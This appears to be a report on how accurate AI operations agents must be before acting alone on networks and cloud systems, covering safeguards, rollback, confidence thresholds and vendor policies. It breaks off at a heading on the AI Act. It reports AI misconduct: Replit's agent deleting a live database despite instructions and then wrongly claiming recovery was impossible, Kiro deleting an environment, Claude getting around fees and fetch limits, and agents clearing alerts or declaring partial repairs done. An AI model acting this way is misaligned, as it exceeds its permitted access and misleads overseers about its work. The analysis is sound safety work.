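An operator can accept a less accurate agent if other safeguards stop its mistakes before they do harm. An agent with 95 percent accuracy, behind automatic checks that block nine out of ten of its mistakes, makes no more wrong changes than an agent with 99.5 percent accuracy and no checks. The agent and its safeguards together must still meet the operator's reliability threshold.

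In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recommend that the model draft a change and that separate controllers, verifiers and authorisation rules decide whether it takes effect. They argue that models have become better at interpreting evidence and writing changes, but that this doesn't settle when an operator should trust a system to change its network.

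### One change, six safeguards

Suppose calls are failing in one region because of a faulty software update. The agent wrongly diagnoses a congested link and proposes moving traffic to another router. The commands are correct and the new route works, but the change won't fix the fault. An operator might apply six safeguards before such a change reaches the whole network.

| Safeguard | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
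| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission limit | Forbidden actions and targets, too many changes at once | A wrong action that the agent has permission to take |
| Dry run | Mistyped names, changes that reach further than intended | Effects that appear only under live traffic |
| Rule and property check | Loops, lost connections, broken security rules | A valid change that answers the wrong diagnosis |
| Small first rollout | Harm that appears quickly at one site | Harm that needs time or scale to appear |
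| Monitoring | Visible deterioration, a fault that persists | Damage that leaves the service looking healthy |
| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it shortens the harm | Lost data, failed calls, congestion that sustains itself |

Software outside the model has to enforce permission limits, because a model may ignore a written instruction. Google gives agents their own identities instead of an engineer's credentials, grants access only when they need it, and limits how often they can act. Fu and colleagues found that forbidden changes were common in failed runs, so a strict limit would block many real errors. But the agent in this example has permission to move traffic between regional routers, so the limit doesn't block its proposal.

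In a dry run, software works out what a change would do without making it, so it would expose a command that affects 300 sites instead of the intended three. In this case, however, the dry run shows traffic moving as the agent intended.

The next check tests whether the network has the properties it must always have. Bilal and colleagues list the common ones: traffic from one point can reach another, traffic can't reach places where it is forbidden, certain traffic passes through a firewall, and no traffic loops. The tool Batfish builds a model of the network from its configuration files and tests such properties before a change takes effect. Another tool, VeriFlow, sits between the network's controller and its devices and blocks unsafe rules.

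A change can be unsafe while it is being applied, even if the final state is safe. If one router receives its new route before its neighbour does, traffic may circle between them until the neighbour is updated. The check must therefore cover the intermediate states as well as the final one. Even a sound check covers only the properties and the network state in its model, as Bilal and colleagues point out. It can't rule out outdated data, a defect in the checker, or equipment that doesn't carry out the command.

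The rerouted traffic reaches its destination without looping, so the proposal passes every formal check. These checks have no information about the real cause of the fault, so they can't compare the change with it. Passing also doesn't show that the operator wanted that change. If two changes pass but send traffic along different paths, Bilal and colleagues want the agent to ask which one to use.

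The small rollout could give the first sign that the diagnosis is wrong. After the operator moves one site's traffic, calls there keep failing. But the operator will notice this only if it checks whether the fault has gone. Many rollout tests check only for new harm, and moving one site's traffic causes none. If the operator then moves the whole region's traffic, the second router may become overloaded.

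Monitoring has a similar weakness. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) describes services that keep running and look healthy after an agent has acted on stale information, repeated an action or applied only part of a change. A system may also enter a fallback mode that quietly relaxes its rules. For example, if a firewall stops filtering, calls still connect and the usual graphs look normal.

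### Why rollback is hard

Rolling back one setting on one router is simple if nothing else has changed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google warn that such simple rollbacks are becoming less common. When developers release dozens of changes in quick succession, going back to yesterday's version may also remove a security patch released since. They therefore prefer to switch off a single feature or apply a small corrective patch rather than return to an old version.

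An agent's task may also involve several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits files, inserts records into a database, updates a configuration and calls a web service. A database can undo its own writes, but no single mechanism covers all four. If two agents work at once, reversing one agent's changes must not reverse the other's. The paper proposes labelling every action with the task it belongs to, so that software can find and reverse all of a task's effects. The software restores an old version where the system keeps one, and otherwise takes a compensating action, such as cancelling an order the agent placed.

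*POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before anyone approves the action, so a reviewer can inspect them. If no recovery steps exist, the operator finds out before the change.

Restoring a setting doesn't always restore the service, as KDDI's staff found when they put the old route back. An operator therefore has to test whether a rollback restores the service under realistic load, as well as the old configuration.

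### Two checks with a shared blind spot

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes a year and 50 are wrong. Two checks examine each change, and in tests each check misses 10 percent of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of wrong changes get past both (0.10 × 0.10), or about one every two years.

Now suppose both checks read the same out-of-date inventory of the network and therefore miss the same 8 percent of wrong changes. Each check still misses 10 percent in total, so its test results look the same as before, but about four wrong changes now get through both checks every year.

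| Wrong changes that neither check can detect | Wrong changes that pass both checks, per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 2.6 |
| 8% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 5.0 |

In the bottom row, the second check adds nothing. Even a 1 percent blind spot nearly doubles the number of wrong changes.

The blind spot also raises the accuracy the agent needs. If the operator can tolerate one wrong change per 1,000 proposals, an agent with no checks needs 99.9 percent accuracy. With two independent checks, 90 percent is enough. With the 8 percent blind spot, the agent needs about 98.8 percent.

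A third check that reads the same inventory as the first two wouldn't help much. A small first rollout might, because it tests the change on real equipment. If it caught half of the wrong changes that the existing checks miss, the number getting through would fall from four a year to about two. An operator should choose checks that rely on different information, and test them together on the same wrong changes to see which changes they all miss.

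Using more language models as checks can also help less than expected. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models a system in which three agents vote. On tasks where the strongest agent rarely fails, most of the vote's failures in this model occur because the two weaker agents fail together and outvote it. The calculation may overstate the problem because it assumes that two agents agree whenever they both fail.

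Checks also block some good changes. If each of the two checks independently rejects 2 percent of correct proposals, the operator loses about 38 of the 950 good repairs. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a gate that withholds answers can't increase the number of correct ones. Likewise, if checks can only block changes, an agent that can repair 60 percent of faults will repair at most 60 percent even when the checks are perfect, so someone has to handle the rest.

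### Google's gateway

At Google, an agent called AI Operator plans repairs but doesn't carry them out. It sends its request to a separate system called Actus, which turns the request into a specific, detailed plan and decides whether the plan may go ahead.

Actus first requires a dry run. It also checks that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action in progress. The risk assessment accounts for the time of day, current software releases, other incidents and how much of the error budget remains. For example, directing traffic away from a group of servers might be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when the rest of the region is near capacity.

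An agent's permission to act can depend on current conditions as well as the type of action. An agent may have permission to make a certain change without approval (level L3 on Google's scale), but if Actus finds an elevated risk or something abnormal in the production system, it downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer.

After a change, Actus keeps checking whether the repair succeeded. Engineers can use its "red button" to block new actions or withdraw L3 permission from every agent at once. Google also wants the underlying tools to be unable to take down production by themselves, whether an agent or a person calls them.

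This design lets Google replace the language model without rebuilding the safeguards, and test a fixed rule about spare capacity much more thoroughly than it could test a model. But the downgrade works only if the risk assessment detects the danger. A harmless-looking change based on a wrong diagnosis would have an open incident to justify it and could pass the dry run. When Actus does hand over a request, the engineer may be no better at spotting the mistake, as experiments on human reviewers suggest.

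Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often Actus blocks or downgrades requests, or how many bad changes get past it. Without those numbers, an outsider can't calculate how much Actus lowers the accuracy AI Operator needs.

### The assurance contract

Bilal and colleagues propose that operators write down what an agent must do at each level of authority. They call this an assurance contract, although it is a technical specification and not a legal agreement. It has five parts:

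- the tools the agent may use to read, propose and execute;
- the evidence it must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts;
- the checks it can't bypass;
- the procedure for rollout, rollback and keeping records;
- budgets for tool use, time, uncertainty and risk.

For a network agent, the contract might allow route changes in one region but require two independent measurements of congestion, a property check, and a trial at one site. If the agent runs out of time or can't get the second measurement, it must stop and escalate.

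They also suggest a score for the risk of a proposed change:

risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Reach is how much of the network the change could affect, novelty is how far the change differs from those known to be safe, and test coverage is how well the checks test the affected settings. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ, and the agent may act only if the score is below a limit. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1 and the weights are equal, a familiar reset at one site might score 0.02, and an unfamiliar change to core routes might score 0.70.

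However, a weighted sum can score a dangerous change too low. A well-tested, routine change that reaches the whole country would score only 0.33, because its familiarity offsets its reach, yet routine changes can be dangerous too, as when maintenance work led to KDDI's outage. An operator can address this by also setting a fixed limit on the number of users a change may affect, one of the example checks Bilal and colleagues list.

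Their review found less evidence for agents with more authority. Of the 13 operational systems they examined, eight could only retrieve information or diagnose faults, and six of those had evidence from production. The other five could propose or make limited changes. Only one of these had evidence from a real operational case, while researchers had tested the other four in controlled settings. None of the 13 studies evaluated the whole chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback, and none independently assessed its rollback mechanism.

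Thirteen systems is a small sample, and companies may have tested others without publishing the results. Still, an operator that wants to rely on checks and rollback has little published evidence of how well they work together. The contract is also untested, since Bilal and colleagues present it as a template for designing and reporting systems.

### Undoing and trying again

Stratus, the specialised operations agent in SREGym, can undo a bad repair and try another. It groups its commands into short transactions, saves a checkpoint for each, and keeps a list of what it has done. If a measure of the fault's severity shows that the change should be reversed, an undo agent undoes the commands, starting with the latest.

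Clark and colleagues credit this mechanism for Stratus' repair rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the highest in their tests. Stratus averaged 1.9 attempts after a right diagnosis and 3.8 after a wrong one. It repaired 62 percent of the faults it had misdiagnosed, while Claude Code, using the same model, repaired 54 percent of its own.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of undoing. The two agents differ in other ways, and Stratus led Claude Code by only 3 points overall, which could easily be chance with 270 runs for each agent. Unrelated disturbances put Claude Code ahead because they hurt Stratus much more, possibly by making it harder for Stratus to tell whether a repair had helped.

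If an agent could perfectly undo its failed attempts, accuracy on the first attempt would matter less, and pass@k would be a reasonable measure even on a live network. An agent that is right half the time would repair 94 percent of faults within four attempts if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.5⁴). But attempts based on the same wrong diagnosis aren't independent, and customers suffer the effects of each failed attempt until the agent reverses it.

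The agent also needs a reliable way to tell whether a repair worked. In ITBench, a simple program that keeps restarting components can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect. An agent that tries changes until the alert clears may likewise settle on one that leaves the defect in place. Independent tests of recovery, like those in Incident-Arena, would be a better basis for deciding whether to keep a change.

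### Handing over when confidence is low

An operator can also limit an agent's mistakes with Chow's rule, under which the agent acts when its confidence in a proposal is above a cut-off and otherwise escalates. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) likewise weighs the cost of a mistake against the labour cost of a handover.

For this to work, the model's confidence has to help predict whether it will succeed. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is how reliably successes get higher confidence than failures. Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

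A confidence cut-off can fail when an agent is well calibrated and work when it is badly calibrated. Suppose an agent is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its mistakes from its successes. Another agent reports 60 percent confidence whenever it is right and 55 percent whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, but a cut-off of 58 percent would stop every mistake.

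The operator therefore needs discrimination to choose which cases to hand over. Calibration matters when the operator uses the confidence score as a probability, for example to compare it with a break-even accuracy.

Raising the cut-off reduces errors but leaves more work for engineers. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 faults, would get 900 right, and has a discrimination score of about 0.89.

| Cases the agent acts on | Right actions | Wrong actions | Error rate | Wrong actions if confidence carried no information |
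| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 100 |
| 920 | 870 | 50 | 5.4% | 92 |
| 800 | 780 | 20 | 2.5% | 80 |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1.0% | 50 |

To reduce its error rate from 10 to 1 percent, this agent must hand over half the cases, including 405 that it would have repaired correctly. If it couldn't tell which cases it was more likely to get wrong, handing over half of them would halve the number of mistakes but leave the error rate at 10 percent.

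Handovers may also increase when engineers are busiest. An agent that passes on half the faults it encounters on an ordinary day may pass on nearly all of them during an unfamiliar regional outage. An operator has to plan for that workload, or its staff may start approving whatever the agent suggests.

### Whether agents know when they are wrong

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline customer service tasks but not on GAIA, which tests research and file handling. On GAIA, it got worse in some of the newest models. Both measures were slightly worse on GAIA's harder tasks.

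Some of the progress in calibration may reflect higher accuracy. A model that always reports 90 percent confidence becomes better calibrated when its accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent, even if it still can't recognise its mistakes. Training a model to predict its own success can have a similar effect. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this with a small agent in text-based games. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, closer to its actual success rate of 5.7 percent per step. Much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Discrimination early in the task also improved, but only by 0.05 to 0.10.

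On programming tasks, models' confidence has been a poor filter for failures. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested predictions of success on 100 difficult software changes. In 62 percent of the predictions about failed attempts, the models gave a chance of success of 70 percent or more, so a 70 percent cut-off would have let most of the failures through. Asking the reviewing model to look for reasons why the change might be wrong reduced its share from 72 to 45 percent, which is still far too high for a core network. The models tested are older than the current leaders, which may do better.

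*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is somewhat more positive. It found that agents' confidence scores were useful for ranking cases, although they were consistently too high. If the ranking is good, an operator can correct the scores using past results. For example, if an agent has been right in 70 percent of the cases where it reported 90 percent confidence, the operator can treat 90 as 70. This correction cannot separate successes from failures that received the same score.

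Tests closer to operations are limited. *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling* (2026) examined confidence on three telecom benchmarks and noted that such benchmarks usually measure only accuracy. Its tasks are questions about telecom standards and 5G software, not repairs to a live network. The agents in Incident-Arena usually declared the job complete after a partial repair. This doesn't measure calibration, but it is a bad sign for any system that relies on agents to report their own failures.

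A system can also compute confidence from the agent's work instead of asking the model how confident it is. *ARGUS* (2026), a tool for diagnosing cloud incidents, assigns a confidence label using fixed rules based on how many of its queries succeeded and how many other kinds of source, such as repair manuals and past incidents, contributed. An engineer can easily check this label, but it measures how much evidence the agent gathered, not whether the agent understood it.

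The operator should also set the cut-off in software outside the model. *Act or Escalate?* found that models differ substantially in how readily they escalate, so switching models could change the number of unsupervised actions even with the same instructions.

### Testing a cut-off

If an operator tries 20 cut-offs on the same past cases and keeps the one with the fewest errors, it will probably overestimate how well that cut-off works. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) describes a more careful method for systems that answer telecom questions and refer some of them to a human expert. The method starts with the strictest confidence cut-off and lowers it step by step, using statistical tests that allow for the number of cut-offs tried. The operator then chooses among the cut-offs that meet its requirement.

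Only the cases an agent acts on count as evidence of its reliability. If it acts on half the faults it sees, the operator needs about 600 faults to collect the 299 error-free actions that show 99 percent reliability. At 200 faults a year, that takes three years of shadow running.

Conformal prediction is a related method with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose engineers have 99 past faults with known causes that they did not use to develop the agent. For each fault, they calculate a score for how poorly the true cause fitted the agent's answer, for example 1 minus the confidence the agent gave to that cause. They take the 90th smallest score as the limit. For a new fault, the agent lists every possible cause whose score is within the limit. The list has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the true cause, even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated.

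An operator could let the agent act when the list contains one cause and escalate when it contains several. But the agent could still be wrong in more than 10 percent of the cases where it acts. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) explains that the guarantee is an average over cases and doesn't apply separately to each kind. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 faults produce a list with one cause, and 100 of the 1,000 lists omit the true cause. If all 100 are among the 700, the agent will be wrong in 14 percent of its actions.

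The guarantee also does not ensure that difficult faults produce longer lists. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls that property essential in practice, so an operator has to test for it separately.

The method also assumes that new faults resemble old ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested the method on five models that predict the risk of kidney disease, with a target of covering 90 percent of correct predictions. Four of the models met the target on patients from the original dataset, but coverage fell to between 21 and 25 percent for all five on patients from a different dataset. A phone network could have the same problem after it adds equipment from a new manufacturer or during a rare national outage.

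Finally, a conformal method can't make up for a weak model. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) used one to enlarge the boxes that software drew around railway signals in pictures. The share of detected signals that lay completely inside their boxes rose from 11 to 92 percent, but the method didn't help with signals that the software had missed. Similarly, a weak model's list of possible causes may have a valid guarantee but be so long that the agent has to escalate almost every fault.

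### Actions that can tolerate a fallible agent

Whether an agent can afford to be wrong depends on what a rollback would restore and how far the harm could spread first.

| Action | What undoing it restores | Possible reach of a mistake | Could a fallible agent act alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resetting a base station that has already failed | Little to restore | One site | Yes |
| Switching off a new feature at one site | The previous behaviour | One site | Yes, with checks |
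| Moving traffic between regional routers | The old route, but not dropped calls | One region | In small steps, with spare capacity |
| Changing routes in the core | The old setting, but perhaps not the service | The whole country | No |
| Deleting subscriber records | Nothing, without a working backup | Every subscriber | No |

For the actions in the top two rows, accuracy well below 95 percent may be enough, because a mistake does little harm and the agent or an engineer can quickly try something else. The operator still needs to limit how many sites the agent can change at once, since the same mistake at 1,000 sites would do much more harm.

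Similar actions can carry very different risks. Bilal and colleagues consider it generally safe to switch to another copy of a front-end program that stores no data. Changing which copy of a database is the primary can put records in the wrong order or lose them. An operator therefore has to classify the risk of each action on each system, instead of giving an agent general permission to "switch to the backup".

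*Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or would cost too much. By that definition, a core route change can be irreversible even if an engineer can restore the old setting in seconds, because the congestion it causes may take days to clear. The same applies to opening the wrong circuit breaker on a power grid if other lines then overload. For such actions, rollback doesn't lower the accuracy the model needs, but checks made beforehand can lower it as far as the operator can show that they stop the dangerous mistakes.

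Engineers can make some irreversible actions reversible. They can let an agent only mark subscriber records as deleted, and have a separate process remove them after 30 days. They can also require a tested backup before the agent changes a database's structure. But if an emergency call fails while the agent is trying its next repair, they can't undo the failure.

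## What do operators require before a model may act, and what has gone wrong?

Google lets an agent repair some of its live systems without approval. Microsoft sells an agent that can also make repairs without approval, while Amazon sells one that needs approval before every change. Their documents give no accuracy figure that an agent must reach before it may act alone. Google comes closest, with a written procedure for giving its agents more autonomy and a graded set of test data.

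### Google's promotion rules

Google's agents start at L2, where an engineer must approve each repair. To reach L3, an agent must show "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on incidents for which human experts have verified the right answer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that the tests should be stricter when the unsupervised action is riskier. A promotion covers only specific, well-defined incidents, such as a local capacity shortage or a known type of temporary failure.

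A success rate can only be significantly better than some other rate, so "statistically significant" doesn't set a threshold by itself. An agent that gets 60 out of 100 incidents right does significantly better than a coin toss at the usual 5 percent level. Google presumably compares its agents with something much more demanding, but the paper doesn't give the comparison, the success rate or the number of incidents.

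Google grants its agent, AI Operator, permission to act on one type of incident at a time, so the number of incidents of each type matters. The agent has run on thousands of incidents in total. If 3,000 incidents were split evenly among 100 types and the agent made no mistakes, each type would have 30 error-free trials, enough to support a reliability of only about 90 percent. All 3,000 together would support 99.9 percent, but only as an average across all types.

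Google also has a commercial reason to promote its agents. It expects AI coding tools to quadruple the pace of software development, and it doesn't think agents that only give advice can keep the cost of operations steady. Google's commercial interest in L3 isn't evidence that an agent is ready for it.

Google also limits where it uses agents. Malesevic and Heiser, two of the paper's authors, write in a separate Google Cloud article that the company sees no need to replace conventional automation that already works. Each agent must have an automated or manual backup, and business continuity plans must allow for the AI failing.

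### Bronze, silver and gold

Google grades its test data bronze, silver or gold, depending on how it obtained the answers. Bronze answers come from software that labels past incidents using rules of thumb. Silver answers also come from software, but Google has checked their quality against the gold answers, which human experts have verified.

Bronze answers can make an agent look worse or better than it is. If an agent is right about 95 percent of incidents, the bronze answers are right about 90 percent, and the two make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on only about 86 percent. But if the agent and the labelling software tend to make the same mistakes, the agent's score will be too high. To estimate the agent's true accuracy, Google's engineers regularly review a varied sample of incidents by hand.

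Google collects many of its gold answers during ordinary work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which action fixed it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. This saves a lot of labelling, but it has the same weakness as approving an agent's proposals. A tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion at the end of a long incident, and it then becomes a gold answer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often engineers correct the suggestions.

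Google tests its agent nightly on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the agent's reasoning, but the proposed mitigation must match the gold answer exactly. An agent that proposes switching off a faulty feature gets no credit if the engineer rolled back the program instead, even if both would have restored the service. This makes the agent's score too low, which is safer than too high when the score is used to decide whether the agent may act alone.

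Using recent incidents keeps the test up to date but leaves out rare failures. An outage that happens once in ten years will be missing from almost every night's test. Google's current rule suits this limitation because AI Operator may act alone on minor incidents, while an engineer has to accept its proposals for critical operations. The paper doesn't report how many incidents are in each category, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agent's work is unsupervised.

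### Microsoft's default settings

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent manages systems that customers run on Azure, the company's cloud service. *Run modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and a person approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports what it did. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and Autonomous for test systems and routine checks.

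The defaults don't follow this advice. The agent-wide setting defaults to Review, but each incident response plan has its own setting, which defaults to Autonomous. The agent-wide setting applies only where a plan has none. So a customer who writes a plan for production incidents and leaves its setting alone has let the agent act unsupervised, perhaps without realising it. The agent still needs permission to change the system, and it asks for temporary access if it has none. In an October 2025 product update, Microsoft had written that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval.

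Review mode requires approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email or post a message to staff without asking, unless the customer adds another control. To change infrastructure, the agent can run any command that Azure's command-line tool offers, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*.

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. At 200 faults a year, four weeks would produce about 15. Fifteen right proposals in a row support a reliability of only about 82 percent, and if they cover several kinds of fault, the evidence for each kind is much weaker. Reviewers also often approve wrong proposals, so consistent approval doesn't prove that the proposals were right.

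For some actions, 82 percent may be enough. Microsoft's example is restarting a slow web application, which might cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. But the same two to four weeks apply to every action, even though a change to a customer's main database would need far more evidence.

### Amazon's operations agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has been more cautious with its equivalent, AWS DevOps Agent. In December 2025, AWS advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions. AWS added the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026, and Takayama (2026) tested the feature three days later in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*.

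The feature is off until the customer creates a role for the agent and enables it. An operator then has to approve every change. The standard role allows almost anything except changes to identities and credentials, but it only sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions. After each approval, the agent receives temporary credentials for only that operation on that resource.

Even with a customer's approval, the agent won't delete a server, a database table or other resources, because Amazon wants people to do that with their own credentials. It also won't change the boundaries on its own permissions.

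Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. When a network route was missing, the agent found the problem, asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered. When a firewall rule was missing, the agent planned to restore it, but the software blocked the operation because it wasn't on Amazon's list of supported actions. The narrow permissions that block dangerous actions also prevented a useful repair, and a person would have had to finish the job.

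### Autonomy in telecom networks

Phone companies usually describe their autonomy by level, which gives little indication of how many changes a model makes without approval. In a 2025 survey by IBM and TM Forum, telecom executives rated their own networks 1.9 on average on the scale from 0 to 5. *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026), ovr.news' AI summary of a trade press article, reports a more recent TM Forum estimate of between 1.5 and 2.1 for the industry. The summary also reports that most operators are automating existing processes instead of building new autonomous ones.

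Under the survey's definition, a level 2 network can run some operations from start to finish using rules that engineers have fixed in advance, so it may make thousands of unsupervised changes a day without a language model choosing any of them. An operator can reach level 4 in work largely unrelated to repairing faults. IBM's examples include Telefónica Vivo's planning of its transmission network and a system from Ericsson and TDC NET that saves energy in the radio network. People can correct a bad plan before anyone builds it, but they don't have that chance when an agent changes a core router.

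Many operators don't intend to reach level 4 everywhere. IBM found that they often stop at level 3 in some parts of the network because gaps in the data or regulatory limits outweigh the extra return. A senior executive at Orange told the researchers that the company chooses the level for each part according to business needs.

The Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison has one of the larger deployments of agents. TM Forum reports that it uses them to manage faults in its wireless, microwave and internet protocol networks, which account for 80 percent of its network incidents. Repair time has fallen by 20 percent, and "human and AI co-working coverage" has risen from 20 to more than 80 percent.

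That last figure may not measure autonomy, because co-working could mean that an agent summarises an alarm for an engineer. TM Forum describes the automated process as running from monitoring and diagnosis to "task dispatching", so in many cases a person may still carry out the repair. It doesn't report how many changes took effect without approval, or how many were wrong. The faster repairs are encouraging, but TM Forum compares them only with Indosat's earlier performance, and other improvements may have contributed.

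BT, whose British mobile network carries emergency calls, is building agents with AWS to find the causes of faults and identify the customers affected. ZenML's *Autonomous Network Operations Using Agentic AI* (2025) says the programme is already at level 4 autonomy, but DEV Community's *Making Level 4 Autonomous Networks a reality with British Telecom*, a write-up of BT and AWS's talk on the work, says it "targets" level 4. The DEV Community account is more plausible, because ZenML also says that each use begins with recommendations that people review before execution, which is supervised assistance.

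BT plans to let agents make more decisions alone as results confirm their recommendations, although ZenML mentions no success rate that would trigger this. The rate would have to be very high for an agent that handled all of BT's changes. BT makes about 11,000 network changes a week, so an agent that was 95 percent accurate would get about 550 of them wrong, and one that was 99.9 percent accurate would still get about 11 wrong. Many of those errors might be harmless, but BT has found that even a simple change, such as editing the record software uses to find a service, can cause failures elsewhere in the network.

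### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose software builds applications from written descriptions, deleted a live database belonging to a user, the technology investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin described the incident in public posts. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion couldn't be reversed, but Lemkin recovered the data.

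A more accurate agent would have been less likely to do this, but Replit has so many users that even a very rare mistake will happen to some of them. If agents took 100 million actions a year and one in a million deleted a live database by mistake, 100 users would lose their data every year, even though the agents would be 99.9999 percent reliable in this respect.

Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction to the model. If the agent had lacked write access to the live database, it couldn't have deleted the records, however badly it misunderstood the job. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

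The wrong advice about recovery could have made the damage permanent if Lemkin had believed it. Operators should therefore get information about backups from the system that stores them rather than from the agent that made the mistake.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

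Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access, and argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

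The two accounts are largely compatible. In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The company told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". So Kiro may have made a bad choice that it could carry out only because the engineer had excessive permissions.

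A person with those permissions could also have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but an experienced engineer would rarely do that to fix a small problem. Companies often give their staff broad permissions because they trust their judgment. A permission that is safe enough for an engineer may be too broad for an agent, which is a good reason for Google's rule that agents must not use their developers' credentials.

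The 13-hour Cost Explorer outage lasted about as long as the total downtime that 99.9 percent availability allows in a year and a half. If all 39 regions had equal traffic, though, the loss would equal that of a 20-minute worldwide outage. Limiting the change to one region did far more to contain the harm than a modest improvement in the model's accuracy could have.

Employees linked a second incident to another Amazon tool, Q Developer, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had told the Financial Times that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", so there may have been an internal problem that no customer saw. One senior employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

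In both cases, the engineers would normally have got a second person's approval but did not, according to the Financial Times. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A second engineer would probably notice a proposal to delete a whole environment more easily than a subtle routing error. But most of the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a clearly dangerous command, so a ban on deletions, like the one in AWS DevOps Agent, seems more dependable than peer review.

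### Claude on real websites

Accuracy is even less useful as a safeguard when an agent completes its task by going around a restriction. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour that the company had found in its Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
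- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. None of the four categories concerns an agent that repairs infrastructure, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many tasks Claude attempted. The cases are still relevant to operators because network agents also work with tools and restrictions.

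A grader that checked only the answer would mark a run as correct even if Claude had found the data by avoiding a fee. A more capable model might find more ways around restrictions, so its accuracy could rise while its behaviour got worse. An operator therefore has to test separately for forbidden actions, including in runs where the repair succeeded.

Narrower permissions would have prevented some of these actions, but only if the model couldn't get around them. The shortened links show how a limit inside one tool can fail. Similarly, if an operator removes the core routers from the list of devices an agent's tool can contact, the agent may still be able to reach them by logging in to another machine that has access, so the routers themselves need to reject the agent's commands.

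Anthropic could have let Claude practise with the web form on a copy of the website. It has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is the simplest way to narrow a model's permissions. An operator can also withhold live access during testing, but an agent that repairs a live network eventually needs access to that network.

Monitoring matters too, because a mistake becomes harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed. If nobody noticed a forbidden change to a network like BT's for two months, engineers would make about 95,000 more changes, and undoing the forbidden one could break any that depended on it.

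## What do laws and safety standards require?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main international guidance on AI in industrial control systems sets a minimum accuracy that a model must reach before it may run infrastructure unsupervised. Both leave that number to the companies involved. Regulators of power grids and aircraft do set numerical limits on accidents and recovery times, which apply whatever technology a company uses.

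### When the AI Act applies

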